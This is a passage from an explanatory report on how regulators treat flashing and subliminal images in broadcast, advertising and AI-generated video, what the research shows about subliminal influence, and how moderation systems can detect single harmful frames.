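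The ASA's *Citroen UK Ltd* concerns an advertisement that had already passed a Harding test "with caution". About 304 small copies of the word "YES" alternated between black and white, with a larger "YES" flashing in the middle. Ofcom counted seven flashes in just over half a second, which is roughly the rate produced by a change on every frame at 25 frames a second. The small words covered nearly 40% of the screen and broke the limits. The large one covered about 15% and would have been acceptable by itself, so stopping the small words from flashing would have been enough to fix the sequence.

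The broadcasters relied on Clearcast's approval and the test certificate. The test's manufacturer said it had since improved its detection of such patterns. The ASA nevertheless upheld the ten complaints and banned the advertisement in its existing form. Some of the complainants had reported symptoms, including a seizure. The advertising rule forbids effects likely to harm photosensitive viewers and, unlike rule 2.12, has no exception for a warning.

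Five years earlier, the ASA had cleared a Dolce & Gabbana advertisement after one woman reportedly had a seizure, according to Out-Law News' *BBC broke epilepsy rule with flashing Olympics logo, rules Ofcom*. That advertisement had also passed the Harding test. In the Citroën case, however, Ofcom measured the sequence and found a breach. A "pass with caution" result is therefore a good reason to measure the sequence by hand or repair it before publication.

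#### Flash photography in the news

Photographers' flashes at a live event are the clearest case for a warning, since a broadcaster can't control them and the event itself may be news. Ponsford reported in *Ofcom: TV press conference needed health warning* that Ofcom criticised Sky News for showing a press conference with the football manager Sam Allardyce without a warning. The BBC also showed 13 seconds of excessive flashing from a royal engagement photocall. The Independent reported that the BBC had given a warning on its six o'clock news but forgotten it at ten.

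### Whom a warning protects

A warning helps only viewers who know it applies to them. Of the 560 people with definite seizures after the *Pokémon* episode, about 425 had never had one before. A warning would have prevented at most about 135 of the seizures, or 24%, even if everyone who had had a seizure before knew they were photosensitive, saw the warning and switched off. The proportion could differ in an older audience.

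Viewers who do know they are photosensitive need the warning early enough to act on it. W3C's *Understanding Success Criterion 2.3.1* rejects a control for turning off the flashing as a solution, because a seizure could start before most people could use it. A warning caption that appears with the first flash comes too late for the same reason.

A warning is even less adequate when a video is repeated often. In 2007, the music channel Fizz TV showed a text warning before a music video. Ofcom (2007) found seven sequences in the video that exceeded the limits, each with four to ten flashes. Most of the flashing came from rapid cuts between close-ups of an actor and black frames. Ofcom decided the warning did not make the flashing less serious. It was also concerned that music channels often repeat videos, which increases the risk of exposure.

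An autoplaying feed combines these problems. It starts the next clip before the viewer can read a warning, and it may play a short clip on a loop. Ofcom makes a related point about offensive material in trailers, which people come across without having chosen to watch them, as they do with almost every clip in a feed.

A warning there would be useful only if the platform showed a still, unpatterned screen before the clip, waited for the viewer to press play, turned off looping, and kept the warning attached when someone shared the clip. Even then, pressing play wouldn't show that the viewer understood the risk. Under section 183 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, *Offences of sending or showing flashing images*, it makes no difference whether the images play automatically or only after the viewer presses play.

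## Deciding whether a brief image is subliminal, and whether it has any effect

Software can measure a flash from the frames alone, but whether an image is subliminal also depends on what viewers notice. Regulators disagree about whether a subliminal image has to be invisible or only easy to miss. The first bans responded to an experiment that its author later dismissed, so the rules are older than any good evidence that subliminal images work.

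### Vicary's cinema experiment

On 12 September 1957, James Vicary, an American market researcher, called a press conference to announce a form of advertising that customers wouldn't notice. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* reports that he had spent six weeks flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey, during the film *Picnic*. The slogans appeared every five seconds, too briefly to read.

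Accounts differ on the details. Scientific American puts each flash at three milliseconds, but Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* puts it at 1/3,000 of a second, about a ninth as long. At the shorter length, a two-hour film would have contained less than half a second of advertising. Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* reports claimed sales rises of 57.5% for popcorn and 18.1% for Coca-Cola, whereas B&T attributes the larger rise to Coca-Cola.

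The numbers hardly matter, because Vicary told the trade paper *Advertising Age* in 1962 that he had collected too little data to be meaningful. He also called the invention a "gimmick", according to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?*, and by then his Subliminal Projection Company no longer existed. Nobody has reproduced his results.

Broadcasters tried the technique too. *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages* (Schiller, 2017), a law review article first published in the early 1980s, describes several tests. The BBC flashed a four-word news item and asked viewers to identify it. Of the 430 who replied, 150 claimed to have seen something, but only 20 identified it correctly. In 1958, De Fleur and Petranoff, two academics in Indiana, laid faint words over a television film to tell viewers to watch a presenter named Frank Edwards. Schiller writes as if the audience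 obeyed, but De Fleur and Petranoff found no good evidence of persuasion in *A Televised Test of Subliminal Persuasion* (1959).

### The British ban of 1958

The first British case came within about a year of Vicary's press conference. Television Wales and the West (TWW), a new commercial channel, had been flashing the words "keep watching" at its viewers. The National Archives' *Subliminal advertising* (1958) reproduces a confidential letter about it, which one minister sent to another that October.

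The government already regarded subliminal advertising on television as illegal, as a minister had told Parliament in March. The Post Office, which was responsible for broadcasting, based this view on a schedule to the Television Act 1954. But that schedule covered advertisements, and "keep watching" wasn't clearly an advertisement. The letter suggests relying instead on the regulator's duty to keep out material that offended good taste or public feeling, and recommends asking the government's lawyers.

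TWW offered the simpler defence that people could see the words. The Postmaster General told Parliament on 5 November that TWW had assured the regulator it showed the sign at speeds "at which it could be plainly seen", and had in any case stopped using it on 21 October (Hansard, 1958). The regulator also prohibited subliminal transmissions of every kind, with a possible exception for scientific programmes that openly examined the technique.

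The next day, a minister explained that cinemas were a matter for local licensing authorities (Hansard, 1958). The questioner pointed out that the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, the industry's professional body, had already declared the technique unacceptable. There was no sign that the technique worked, so the industry gave up little by rejecting it.

### The American notice of 1974

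In the United States, the television networks and the National Association of Broadcasters banned subliminal advertisements in June 1958. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, had stated its objections to them in 1957. Silverglate (1990), in *Subliminal Perception and the First Amendment*, reports that bills introduced in Congress in 1958 and 1959 both died in committee.

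The issue returned at Christmas 1973, when several stations showed a commercial for a children's game called Husker-Du with the words "GET IT" superimposed too briefly to notice. The company behind it blamed "an exuberant but misguided young man" at the production house, according to Schiller, and withdrew the commercial.

The FCC responded on 24 January 1974 with a public notice declaring subliminal techniques contrary to the public interest and inconsistent with a broadcaster's obligations, because "whether effective or not such broadcasts are intended to be deceptive". Nobody therefore had to show that "GET IT" had sold any games. FindLaw's *Subliminal perception* shows the notice still listed among the FCC's policies in January 2025.

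The policy is weaker than it sounds. Silverglate explains that the FCC can act only against broadcasters, and only if they knew about the message. The Federal Trade Commission is responsible for the advertiser, and has to show unfair competition or a deceptive practice. A station that unknowingly broadcast someone else's hidden frame would probably face no penalty.

Time reports that the FCC also made an exception for a Midwestern station, reportedly KAKE-TV in Wichita, Kansas, letting it use the technique in an emergency. Schiller describes the message as an appeal to a murderer to contact the police chief, and says the murderer ignored it.

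### The present texts

#### Ofcom

Ofcom's rule 2.11, which bans influencing viewers without their full awareness, takes its wording from section 319 of the Communications Act 2003. An earlier British rule for television advertisements was almost the same but gave very brief images as an example. The present rule has no such example and covers any technique, including sound.

Ofcom's published guidance on the rule is one sentence: "An image (however brief) that can be seen by viewers is not subliminal." TWW used the same defence in 1958. The test is simple to apply if everyone agrees on what viewers can see.

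However, the guidance defines "subliminal", a word that Ofcom's rule doesn't use. The rule depends on awareness, and people can see something without being fully aware of it. A logo that viewers could find if they looked for it, but which almost nobody notices, isn't subliminal under the guidance, yet it could still influence people who aren't "fully aware" of it. The guidance is meant to help broadcasters interpret the rule, and Ofcom decides each case on its own facts, so a broadcaster who relied on the guidance's definition would have a good argument but might still be found to have broken the rule.

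#### The EU audiovisual directive

The European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive has a narrower ban. Article 9 prohibits subliminal techniques in commercial communications (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). These include advertising and sponsorship but not drama, news or political argument. An editor can therefore hide a skull in one frame of a horror series without breaching Article 9, but a sponsor's hidden logo might breach it. The article doesn't define "subliminal technique".

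#### The EU AI Act

The newest text is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under further conditions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets them out as the European Commission reads them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
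2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
4. That behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour, and from the behaviour to the harm. The Commission discusses this link separately, but it works as a fifth condition.

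The Commission's definition of the second condition conflicts directly with Ofcom's guidance. The Commission's guidelines treat images or text in a video as subliminal if they are technically visible but appear too briefly for the conscious mind to register. TWW's defence would fail under this definition, because a visible image can still be subliminal. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the Commission's examples also include misdirection, which a search for brief frames would not detect.

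The guidelines have less authority than the Act. Radel-Cormann describes them as non-binding, so a court could adopt a different definition. They were also published before they were final. In the cover text to its *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), the European Commission approved only a draft, with formal adoption to follow once every language version was ready. Anyone relying on the guidelines should check for the current version. Their examples are hypothetical, and how a regulator would treat one brief image in a real video is a matter of interpretation.

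### Two frames or three

The clearest ruling on a brief image comes from Australia. On 28 October 2007, Network Ten broadcast the ARIA Awards, the country's main music prizes, and flashed sponsors' logos during the segments that introduced the nominees. iTnews' *Channel Ten guilty of subliminal ads* (2008) lists KFC, Toyota, Olay and Chupa Chups among the sponsors. The ABC programme *Media Watch* exposed the practice, and several viewers complained.

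The industry's code, quoted in Crikey's *Back to the 50s* (2008), banned any technique that tried to convey information through messages "below or near the threshold of normal awareness". Because of the word "near", a broadcaster can't avoid the ban by showing that some viewers saw the image.

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) watched the programme in slow motion and frame by frame. ScreenHub's *ACMA* reports that the regulator treated the rapid-cut graphics as a banned technique and found a breach. Network Ten received only a warning.

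*Media Watch* then asked where the threshold was. According to iTnews' *ACMA gives green light for more subliminal ads*, ACMA regarded a two-frame flash as near the threshold of awareness, so unlawful, but a three-frame flash as "at or above" it, so acceptable. The presenter pointed out that, oddly, this seems to mean a flash exactly at the threshold is not near it.

Australian television showed 25 frames a second, so two frames lasted 80 milliseconds and three lasted 120. Sources disagree on how long the ARIA logos lasted. Crikey describes them as single frames, and The Music Network says each lasted 1/25 of a second, but ACMA's explanation refers to two frames. The result is the same for one frame or two.

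Like Ofcom's nine-frame exception for flashes, this limit needs converting to time at other frame rates. At 60 frames a second, three frames last 50 milliseconds, which is shorter than the flash that ACMA found unlawful. If you apply the Australian test to online video, an image lasting 80 milliseconds or less is a likely breach. The ruling doesn't settle whether images lasting between 80 and 120 milliseconds are also a breach.

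Time alone isn't a very good measure either, because a black logo shown on a white background for 80 milliseconds is much easier to see than a pale grey one. ACMA's rule has the practical advantage that two people who count frames will get the same answer.

### A single-frame logo under each text

Suppose a soft-drink company pays to put its logo in one frame of a generated video that runs at 25 frames a second, so the logo is on screen for 40 milliseconds. Most viewers don't notice it, but someone who knows when to look can make it out.

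This logo isn't subliminal under Ofcom's guidance, because viewers can see it. Ofcom could still object under the rule itself that the company exploited the chance to influence people without their being fully aware of it. That objection would be stronger if the company had chosen a single frame to avoid notice. A channel would also have to consider Ofcom's rules on commercial references in programmes.

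Article 9 of the audiovisual directive covers the logo because the company paid for it. Whether the logo breaches Article 9 depends on what "subliminal" means. The Commission's AI guidelines use the word for stimuli too brief or subtle to notice, and add that such techniques have traditionally been prohibited in media advertising. That suggests the Commission would apply the same definition to Article 9 and find a breach. If the editor had added the logo as a joke, without payment, Article 9 probably wouldn't apply.

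The logo meets the definition of a visual subliminal message in the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act. It is less clear whether an AI system "uses" the technique when a person asks for the logo, downloads the clip and publishes it, because viewers then see an ordinary video file. The guidelines refer to systems that show or embed such images, and a generator that puts the logo in the clip arguably embeds it.

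Under the Act, the logo must also distort behaviour or be intended to, so an advertiser could meet this condition without succeeding. But the resulting decision must also be reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and buying one soft drink instead of another falls far short of that. To judge whether harm is significant, the Commission weighs its severity, scale and duration, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the people affected are.

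The harm would be easier to establish if the logo belonged to a betting site and the clip went to people being treated for gambling addiction, who are vulnerable and could lose a lot of money. But someone would still have to show that a 40-millisecond logo could plausibly make a person place a bet, and there is very little evidence that it could.

| Text | Images covered | Must it be likely to have an effect? | The paid soft-drink logo |
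|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom rule 2.11 | Anything that could influence viewers who aren't fully aware of it, but the guidance treats visible images as not subliminal | No | Probably allowed under the guidance, but open to challenge under the rule |
| EU audiovisual directive, Article 9 | Subliminal techniques in commercial communications, with no definition | No | Banned if "subliminal" includes images that viewers could see but don't notice |
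| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Images too brief to register, even if technically visible | Yes, and significant harm must be likely | Not banned |
| FCC notice of 1974 | Subliminal techniques, which the FCC regards as deceptive | No | Contrary to policy, but the broadcaster must know about it |
| Australian code, as ACMA applied it | Messages below or near the threshold of normal awareness | No | Banned |

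The AI Act has one of the broadest definitions of a subliminal image, but it is the least likely of these texts to stop one. Unlike the others, however, it doesn't require intent. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the ban can apply even if neither the provider nor the user meant to manipulate anyone, unless the result was incidental and they had taken appropriate steps to prevent it.

### Finding out what viewers can see

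None of these texts specifies how many viewers have to see an image, or under what conditions, for it to count as visible. In the BBC's early test, 20 of the 430 people who replied identified the four-word message. Four words are hard to guess, so those 20 presumably saw them. Under a literal reading of Ofcom's guidance, the message would then be visible, even though the other 95% of respondents saw nothing or got it wrong.

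Psychologists distinguish two thresholds for seeing a brief image. Below the subjective threshold, people report that they saw nothing. Below the objective threshold, which is lower, they can't identify the image better than chance even when the experimenter makes them guess. Between the two, a person may sincerely deny having seen a logo and still pick the right one from a list more often than chance would predict.

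These thresholds roughly match the two legal definitions. An image below the objective threshold is subliminal under both. An image between the two thresholds is subliminal under the Commission's definition, because people don't consciously register it, but Ofcom could reasonably regard it as visible.

A checker can test for both with a small group of viewers, who watch the clip once at normal speed without knowing that it contains anything unusual. The checker first asks them what they noticed, which tests the subjective threshold, and then makes each of them choose which of four logos was in the clip. With 20 viewers, guessing produces five correct answers on average, and nine or more only about 4% of the time. Nine correct answers are therefore fair evidence that at least some of the viewers could see the logo. A lower score doesn't prove that it was invisible, because a test with 20 viewers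 can easily miss a weak effect.

Whether viewers can see a brief image can depend as much on the surrounding frames as on its duration. An image that immediately follows another can interfere with the brain's processing of the first, an effect called masking. A single-frame logo is often easy to see between two plain black frames but may be impossible to identify in the middle of a fast, cluttered montage.

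Experiments with rapid picture sequences show roughly how long an image must last for people to detect it. In *Detecting Meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per Picture*, Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2014) reported that people could detect a described scene better than chance when each picture lasted only 13 milliseconds. In *Failure to Detect Meaning in RSVP at 27 ms per Picture*, Maguire and Howe (2016) attributed this result to weak masking. With stronger masks, their participants failed at 27 milliseconds but succeeded at 53. One frame at 24 or 25 frames a second lasts about 40 milliseconds, between those two durations, so viewers may or may not see it.

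### How psychologists test for influence

Most of the evidence on unseen images comes from masked priming. The participant looks at the centre of a screen, where a word, the prime, appears for perhaps 20 to 50 milliseconds. A mask, such as a row of random letters, immediately replaces it. Then a second word, the target, appears for long enough to read, and the participant must respond to it quickly, for example by deciding whether it names an animal.

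People tend to classify "dog" slightly faster after the prime "cat" than after "table", so they took in something about the meaning of a word they say they didn't see. The experimenter then asks them to identify the primes in a separate test, because a few participants who did see the words could produce the whole effect.

The basic result is solid. *Mechanisms of Masked Priming*, a meta-analysis by Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet (2009), combined the published experiments and found average effects of about 0.8 standard deviations when participants sorted targets into categories, and about 0.5 when they read words aloud or judged whether strings of letters were real words. These effects are large by the standards of psychology, but they are small changes in the speed of a simple response, and none involved a change of opinion.

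The effect also fades too quickly to make a viewer go and buy popcorn. In *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation* (1996), Greenwald, Draine and Abrams found that the target had to follow within about a tenth of a second of the prime for the prime to have an effect. At 24 frames a second, that is between two and three frames.

### The thirsty students

The best-known modern test of Vicary's idea comes from the Netherlands. In *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies*, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) flashed the name of a drink, Lipton Ice, at students 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each. The students believed they were doing a visual task, counting or spotting letters in strings on the screen. A control group saw a meaningless string made from similar letters instead. Every student then chose between Lipton Ice and a brand of mineral water.

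In the first experiment, with 61 students, the researchers asked people how thirsty they were. In the second, with 105, they gave some of them a salty sweet to make them thirsty. In both experiments, thirsty students who had been exposed to the name chose Lipton Ice more often than thirsty students in the control group, but the name made no reliable difference among students who weren't thirsty.

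This is evidence that an unseen brand name can affect a choice, but the conditions strongly favoured an effect. The students were looking straight at the spot where the name appeared. They already wanted a drink, and the name was that of a drink. They chose immediately afterwards between two options that cost them nothing. The samples were also small. The second experiment divided 105 people into four groups of about 26, and an effect measured in groups of that size can look much larger than it is.

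Later work from the same research group, by Verwijmeren, Karremans and colleagues, narrowed the finding. *The Workings and Limits of Subliminal Advertising* (2011) found that the prime helped a brand only among people who didn't already drink it habitually, since regular customers can't be persuaded much further. *Warning: You Are Being Primed!* (2013) found that telling people about the hidden advertisement weakened its effect, even if the warning came after the exposure. These studies support the original result, but independent replications with much larger samples would be more convincing.

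Older studies mostly found little effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) combined 23 of them and found an average correlation of about 0.06 between subliminal advertising and what people chose, which accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in their choices. The Dutch experiments came later, but their results are compatible with this average, because an effect limited to thirsty people would almost disappear in an average over everyone.

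The strongest evidence for a longer-lasting influence concerns liking rather than buying. In *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli That Cannot Be Recognized*, Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980) showed people irregular shapes several times, for one millisecond each. Participants later did no better than chance at identifying which of two shapes they had seen before, but when asked which they preferred, they chose the one they had seen about 60% of the time. The study had 24 participants and used meaningless shapes, so it doesn't show that brief images can make people prefer one car over another, but it is a reason not to rule out an effect from repeated exposure.

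### What this means for a hidden frame in a video

A single logo in a ten-second clip will probably have no effect, because it lacks nearly all the conditions that produced effects in the Dutch experiments. It appears once, usually away from where the viewer is looking, and the viewer may not want the product and can't choose it in the next few seconds.

A looping ten-second clip with one hidden frame would deliver the 25 exposures of the Dutch experiments in a little over four minutes. Few people watch the same clip for that long, though a shop or waiting room might show one all day. An advertiser could also put the logo in one frame of every second, so that the 25 exposures would take only 25 seconds.

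An advertiser can strengthen the effect only so far, because making the logo larger or brighter, or showing it for longer, gives the brain more to process but also makes people more likely to notice it. One frame at 25 frames a second lasts 40 milliseconds, nearly twice as long as the Dutch primes. Video at 60 frames a second can show an image for as little as 17 milliseconds, so it is better suited to hiding things than traditional television was.

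These findings matter most for the AI Act, because it is the only text that requires a likely effect. To show that a brief image breached Article 5(1)(a), someone would need evidence that it could change an important decision. The experiments show changes in reaction times and in the choice of a free drink, so the provider of a generator could reasonably cite them in its defence.

They are much less relevant to a brief harmful frame, where the concern is distress rather than persuasion. Schiller reports that Warner Brothers acknowledged putting brief images of a death mask in a dream sequence in *The Exorcist*. A young man allegedly fainted soon after seeing one, broke his jaw and sued for $350,000. The lawsuit doesn't establish that the image caused the faint, since the rest of the film could also make people faint. But a lack of persuasion in laboratory studies doesn't show that such a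 frame is harmless.

### Whether to ban something that hardly works

The usual argument for a ban doesn't depend on the size of the effect, because someone who hides a message is trying to get around the viewer's consent even if the attempt fails. Viewers who don't notice an advertisement can't disagree with it, laugh at it, leave the room to avoid it or complain to a regulator. Schiller calls this an attack on autonomy, and the FCC's notice makes a related point about deception.

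Trust is a separate reason for a ban. In 1962, an announcer on the American network CBS told viewers that a programme's credits contained subliminal messages. There were none, and the network later called the announcement a hoax, but many people complained anyway. Viewers who suspect hidden messages have reason to distrust everything else on the channel, and a clear ban lets a broadcaster tell them that it doesn't use any.

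A ban on subliminal advertising also does little harm. Silverglate opposes restrictions on subliminal art but accepts that removing subliminal advertisements would hardly reduce the total amount of advertising, because companies would use other methods. Consumers probably lose nothing useful when a logo has to be visible.

The objections are stronger outside advertising. Silverglate points out that nearly all communication affects people in ways they don't notice, through music, gestures, posture and tone of voice. A broad ban on influence without full awareness would cover most film scores. If a ban applied only to communications with a harmful effect, speakers couldn't know in advance what was legal. Directors also use very brief images for artistic reasons, often in horror films, where viewers have more or less consented to such effects.

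According to Silverglate, a Nevada court ruled in 1989 that the American constitution's protection of free speech doesn't extend to subliminal messages, because listeners have no chance to judge them. The case arose after two young men shot themselves in 1985 after listening to the band Judas Priest. One died at once, and the other survived with severe injuries. Their families blamed the words "do it", supposedly hidden in a song. But after a trial in 1990, the judge found for the band. The words turned out to be a chance combination of other sounds on the recording.

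Requiring disclosure is a possible compromise. A 1984 California bill, which died in committee, would have applied to anyone who knowingly sent the public a subliminal message without disclosing it. The Dutch finding that a warning weakens the effect gives disclosure some support. A warning also works better here than it does for flashing, since viewers don't need to know their own medical history to understand it. But advertisers would have little reason to hide a logo if they had to announce it.

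There is a good case for banning deliberately hidden advertising even if such advertising almost never works, because the ban prevents attempted deception and sacrifices nothing of value. A ban on every brief image would be much harder to justify. Generated video can also contain something that resembles a message but that nobody intended, as in the Judas Priest recording. If a generator accidentally produces a recognisable logo for one frame, the argument from consent is much weaker, because no one was trying to bypass the viewer's consent. A deliberate logo would look the same to the viewer, so a checker would need the prompt, the editing history or an explanation from whoever made the clip to tell the two apart.

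## Finding brief harmful frames in large volumes of video

A flash test can't detect a harmful image in a single frame, because it measures changes in light, not what the picture shows. It would pass the earlier clip of a dark street with a photograph of a mutilated body in one frame. The clip would pass even if the photograph were much brighter, because a single inserted frame makes only one flash.

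Finding the photograph takes an image classifier. Moderation services already use classifiers on video, but often on only some of the frames.

### What a sample of frames misses

A common method is to sample frames at regular intervals and classify each as a still image. This works for a harmful scene that lasts several seconds, but a brief image can fall between two samples.

If a brief image is equally likely to appear at any moment, the chance of catching it is the time it spends on screen divided by the time between samples. At 25 frames a second, one frame lasts 40 ms, so a check that samples once a second has a 4% chance of catching a single-frame image. Sampling twice a second raises the chance to 8%. At one sample a second, the chance of catching an image that lasts three frames is 12%. To be certain of catching a single-frame image, the check has to sample every frame.

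Some services also cap the number of frames they check, which lowers the chance of catching a brief harmful image in a longer video. By default, the service described in Moderation API's *Analyze videos* takes one frame a second, up to ten per video, and spreads them evenly. For video at 24 frames a second, that is about 4% of the frames in a ten-second clip (10 of 240) and 1.4% in a 30-second clip (10 of 720). Customers can change the interval and the cap, but the shortest interval is half a second.

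Large platforms tend to check videos in stages because the best models are too expensive to run on everything. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a light model that screens every upload and a costly one that examines only the suspicious videos, on platforms that receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day. *UNIVID* (2026) describes a similar early filter over all traffic. If the first stage checks only a sample of frames and misses the harmful one, the video may never reach the better model. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *The Temporal Moderation Gap* that about a third of the harmful generated clips that passed a sampled check contained an unsafe frame that a check of every frame would have caught.

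### What services examine and charge

Amazon Rekognition samples two frames a second, according to AWS's *How to decide between Amazon Rekognition image and video API*. OpenAI reported the same rate for Sora's child-safety classifiers. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content in videos* describes a check that judges frames separately and ignores sound, but the check doesn't necessarily examine every frame. The prices below also draw on Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API pricing* and Stream's *Moderation API pricing*.

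| Service | List price | Cost for a ten-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, whole video | $0.10 a minute | 1.7 cents |
| AWS, separate images | $0.001 an image | 24 cents for all 240 frames |
| Google Cloud, explicit content | $0.10 a minute, after 1,000 free minutes a month | 1.7 cents |
| Stream, video file | $0.80 a minute | 13 cents |
| Stream, frames from live video | $4.00 per 1,000 frames | 96 cents for 240 frames |
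| Moderation API | 3 units a frame | 30 units for ten frames |

At AWS's prices, checking every frame of a million ten-second clips would cost $240,000, about 14 times the roughly $17,000 for the sampled check. Large customers can get discounts, and a platform that runs its own classifier pays for computing instead, but classifying 240 frames per clip will still take far more computing than classifying 20.

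AWS also removes what it calls "noisy false positive results" from its video service's output. If the filter discards any label that appears in only one sample, it would also discard a correct detection of a brief frame. A customer who needs to find such frames should ask AWS how the filter works, or test the service on a clip with a brief frame inserted at a known point.

### Comparing every frame with its neighbours

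A checker can cover every frame at a reasonable cost by using the classifier only where something unusual happens:

1. Compare every frame with its neighbours, using a cheap measure of difference.
2. Pick out isolated outliers, meaning frames that differ from the pictures both before and after them.
3. Send only the outliers to an image classifier.
4. Send anything the classifier flags to a person.

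A flash test already decodes every frame and compares it with the one before, so a search for brief harmful frames can reuse much of that work.

The second step has to distinguish a stray frame from an ordinary cut. A stray frame differs sharply from the frames on both sides, but the first frame after a cut differs sharply only from the one before it (Meyer, 2016). Meyer's script for finding bad frames, posted on a video-editing forum, measures the average pixel-by-pixel difference in brightness between two frames. It divides the difference between a frame and the previous one by the difference between the previous two, then does the same with the two frames that follow. If both ratios exceed a threshold (Meyer suggests starting with 2), the script treats the frame as an outlier.

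Suppose neighbouring frames of the street normally differ by 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the photograph differs from the street by 30. The photograph has a ratio of 20 with both the previous and next frames, so the script reports it. The first frame after a cut that also produces a difference of 30 has a ratio of 20 with the previous frame but only 1 with the next, so the script ignores it. The comparison works even if the photograph and the street have the same average brightness, because individual pixels still differ.

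Ratios cause false alarms in very still shots. If neighbouring frames normally differ by 0.02, a compression fault that changes the picture by 0.1 produces a ratio of 5. Another forum user solved this by also requiring a difference of more than 5 on the brightness scale.

Meyer warns that the script fails when two or more bad frames come in a row. In many video generators, each position in the compressed video represents four frames, so a fault in one position could plausibly affect about four frames. A useful check for generated video therefore has to find short runs as well as single frames.

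#### Choosing the least typical frame

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding*, describe a more elaborate version, which ByteDance uses to moderate TikTok. It divides the video into shots and selects two frames from each, one typical and one unusual. A neural network first turns each frame into a list of numbers that represents its content, so that the software can calculate how similar any two frames are. The unusual frame is the one with the highest score on

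½ × (1 − *g*) + ½ × *v*

where *g* is the frame's average similarity to the rest of the shot and *v* is its difference from the frames next to it. Both run from 0 to 1 within each shot.

Suppose the frames of the street have a similarity of 0.98 to one another and 0.30 to the photograph. The photograph is the least typical frame (*g* = 0) and differs most from its neighbours (*v* = 1), so it scores 1. The frames on either side of it have *v* = 0.5 because one neighbour is unusual, but they are as typical as the other street frames, so they score 0.25. Every other frame scores 0.

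Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 videos into which they had inserted photographs of ordinary things, each shown for less than a second. Each method could keep one frame for every two seconds of video.

| How the method chose frames | Videos in which it caught the insert |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 12.9% |
| Largest scores from a shot-boundary detector | 50.9% |
| Typical and unusual frames, compared by colour | 61.7% |
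| Typical and unusual frames, compared by content | 84.7% |

The unusual frames account for almost all of this success. When the researchers replaced them with random frames, the hit rate fell to 8.7%.

These inserts were easier to find than single frames. By the earlier arithmetic, a hit rate of 12.9% with one sample every two seconds implies that they lasted roughly a quarter of a second, or six frames. To save time on long videos, the researchers also compared only 10 frames a second, whereas a search for single frames has to compare every frame. On real footage of crime and violence, where events last longer, the method found 63.8% of events and evenly spaced sampling found 60.6%. The method's advantage is therefore mostly in finding brief events, as this task requires.

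Choosing the frames took a median of 0.86 seconds per video in a timing test on eight videos, using one high-end graphics processor. Zhao and colleagues report that the method finds substantially more brief harmful content on TikTok, but warn that it can increase false alarms and the work for human reviewers.

### Using shot detectors and broadcast checks

Much of the software for the first two steps already exists. Editors and researchers use shot-boundary detectors, which find the cuts in a video, to divide footage into shots. *Ridiculously Fast Shot Boundary Detection with Fully Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that one detector could process video at 121 times normal speed on a single graphics card. At that speed, one card could have kept up with Kling's first 200 million clips, if they averaged five seconds.

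A stray frame has a sudden change on each side, so a shot detector could report it as a shot one frame long. Ordinary settings prevent this by requiring shots to be longer. *Kairos* (2026) and *FactorJEPA* (2026), which use different detectors to prepare video for AI research, both set a minimum shot length of 15 frames, or 625 ms at 24 frames a second. This suits their purpose, but someone looking for stray frames has to reduce the minimum to one frame.

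The newest detectors need a larger change because they are designed to ignore brief events. In *PERSIST*, Lin, Stippel and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to report a cut only if the picture changes and stays changed. They tested it on 2,727 videos with simulated flashes, text overlays, film damage and other brief events. They adjusted it and TransNet V2, a standard detector, to find about the same share of real cuts. At those settings, it wrongly reported 723 brief events as cuts, compared with 1,459 for TransNet V2. This makes it better for detecting shots but worse for finding stray frames if the checker uses only its list of cuts.

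The detector's internal measurements would be more useful. Lin and colleagues compare the frames 4, 8 and 12 before a point with those the same distance after it, to decide whether the picture has returned to its earlier state. A search for stray frames could use the same comparison and keep the events that their detector discards. If the frames four before and four after a point match, but those between them are very different, the frames between are a candidate. The four-frame comparison can bracket up to seven frames when it is centred on the insert, so it can also find several bad frames in a row.

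Broadcasters and film companies also check for stray frames, but mainly as technical faults. Venera's *Pulsar*, a commercial quality-control product, lists "Flash Frames" and "Photosensitive Epilepsy" as separate checks. In the European Broadcasting Union's test *Constant Colour Frames*, "flash frames" is another name for frames that are mostly a single colour, such as black frames left by an editing error. The test has adjustable minimums for duration and area, which the union's example sets at three frames and 90% of the picture. The test would miss the photograph at any duration setting because the photograph isn't a single colour.

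The film industry's list of picture faults, published by MovieLabs, includes corrupt frames that show part of a different frame, and temporary footage that someone forgot to remove. It lists excessive violence or nudity separately, under content policy. A brief harmful frame is both a picture fault and a content policy problem, so the technical check has to pass its results to the content check.

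Netflix's check for faulty pixels looks for much smaller defects but also relies on neighbouring frames. TVBEurope's *How Netflix automates pixel error detection to enhance QC process* describes a neural network that analyses five consecutive frames at a time to tell a glitch from an intended bright spot. It works at full resolution because shrinking the picture could hide a small fault. Using full resolution would also help detect a stray image that fills only part of the frame.

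### False alarms over 240 frames

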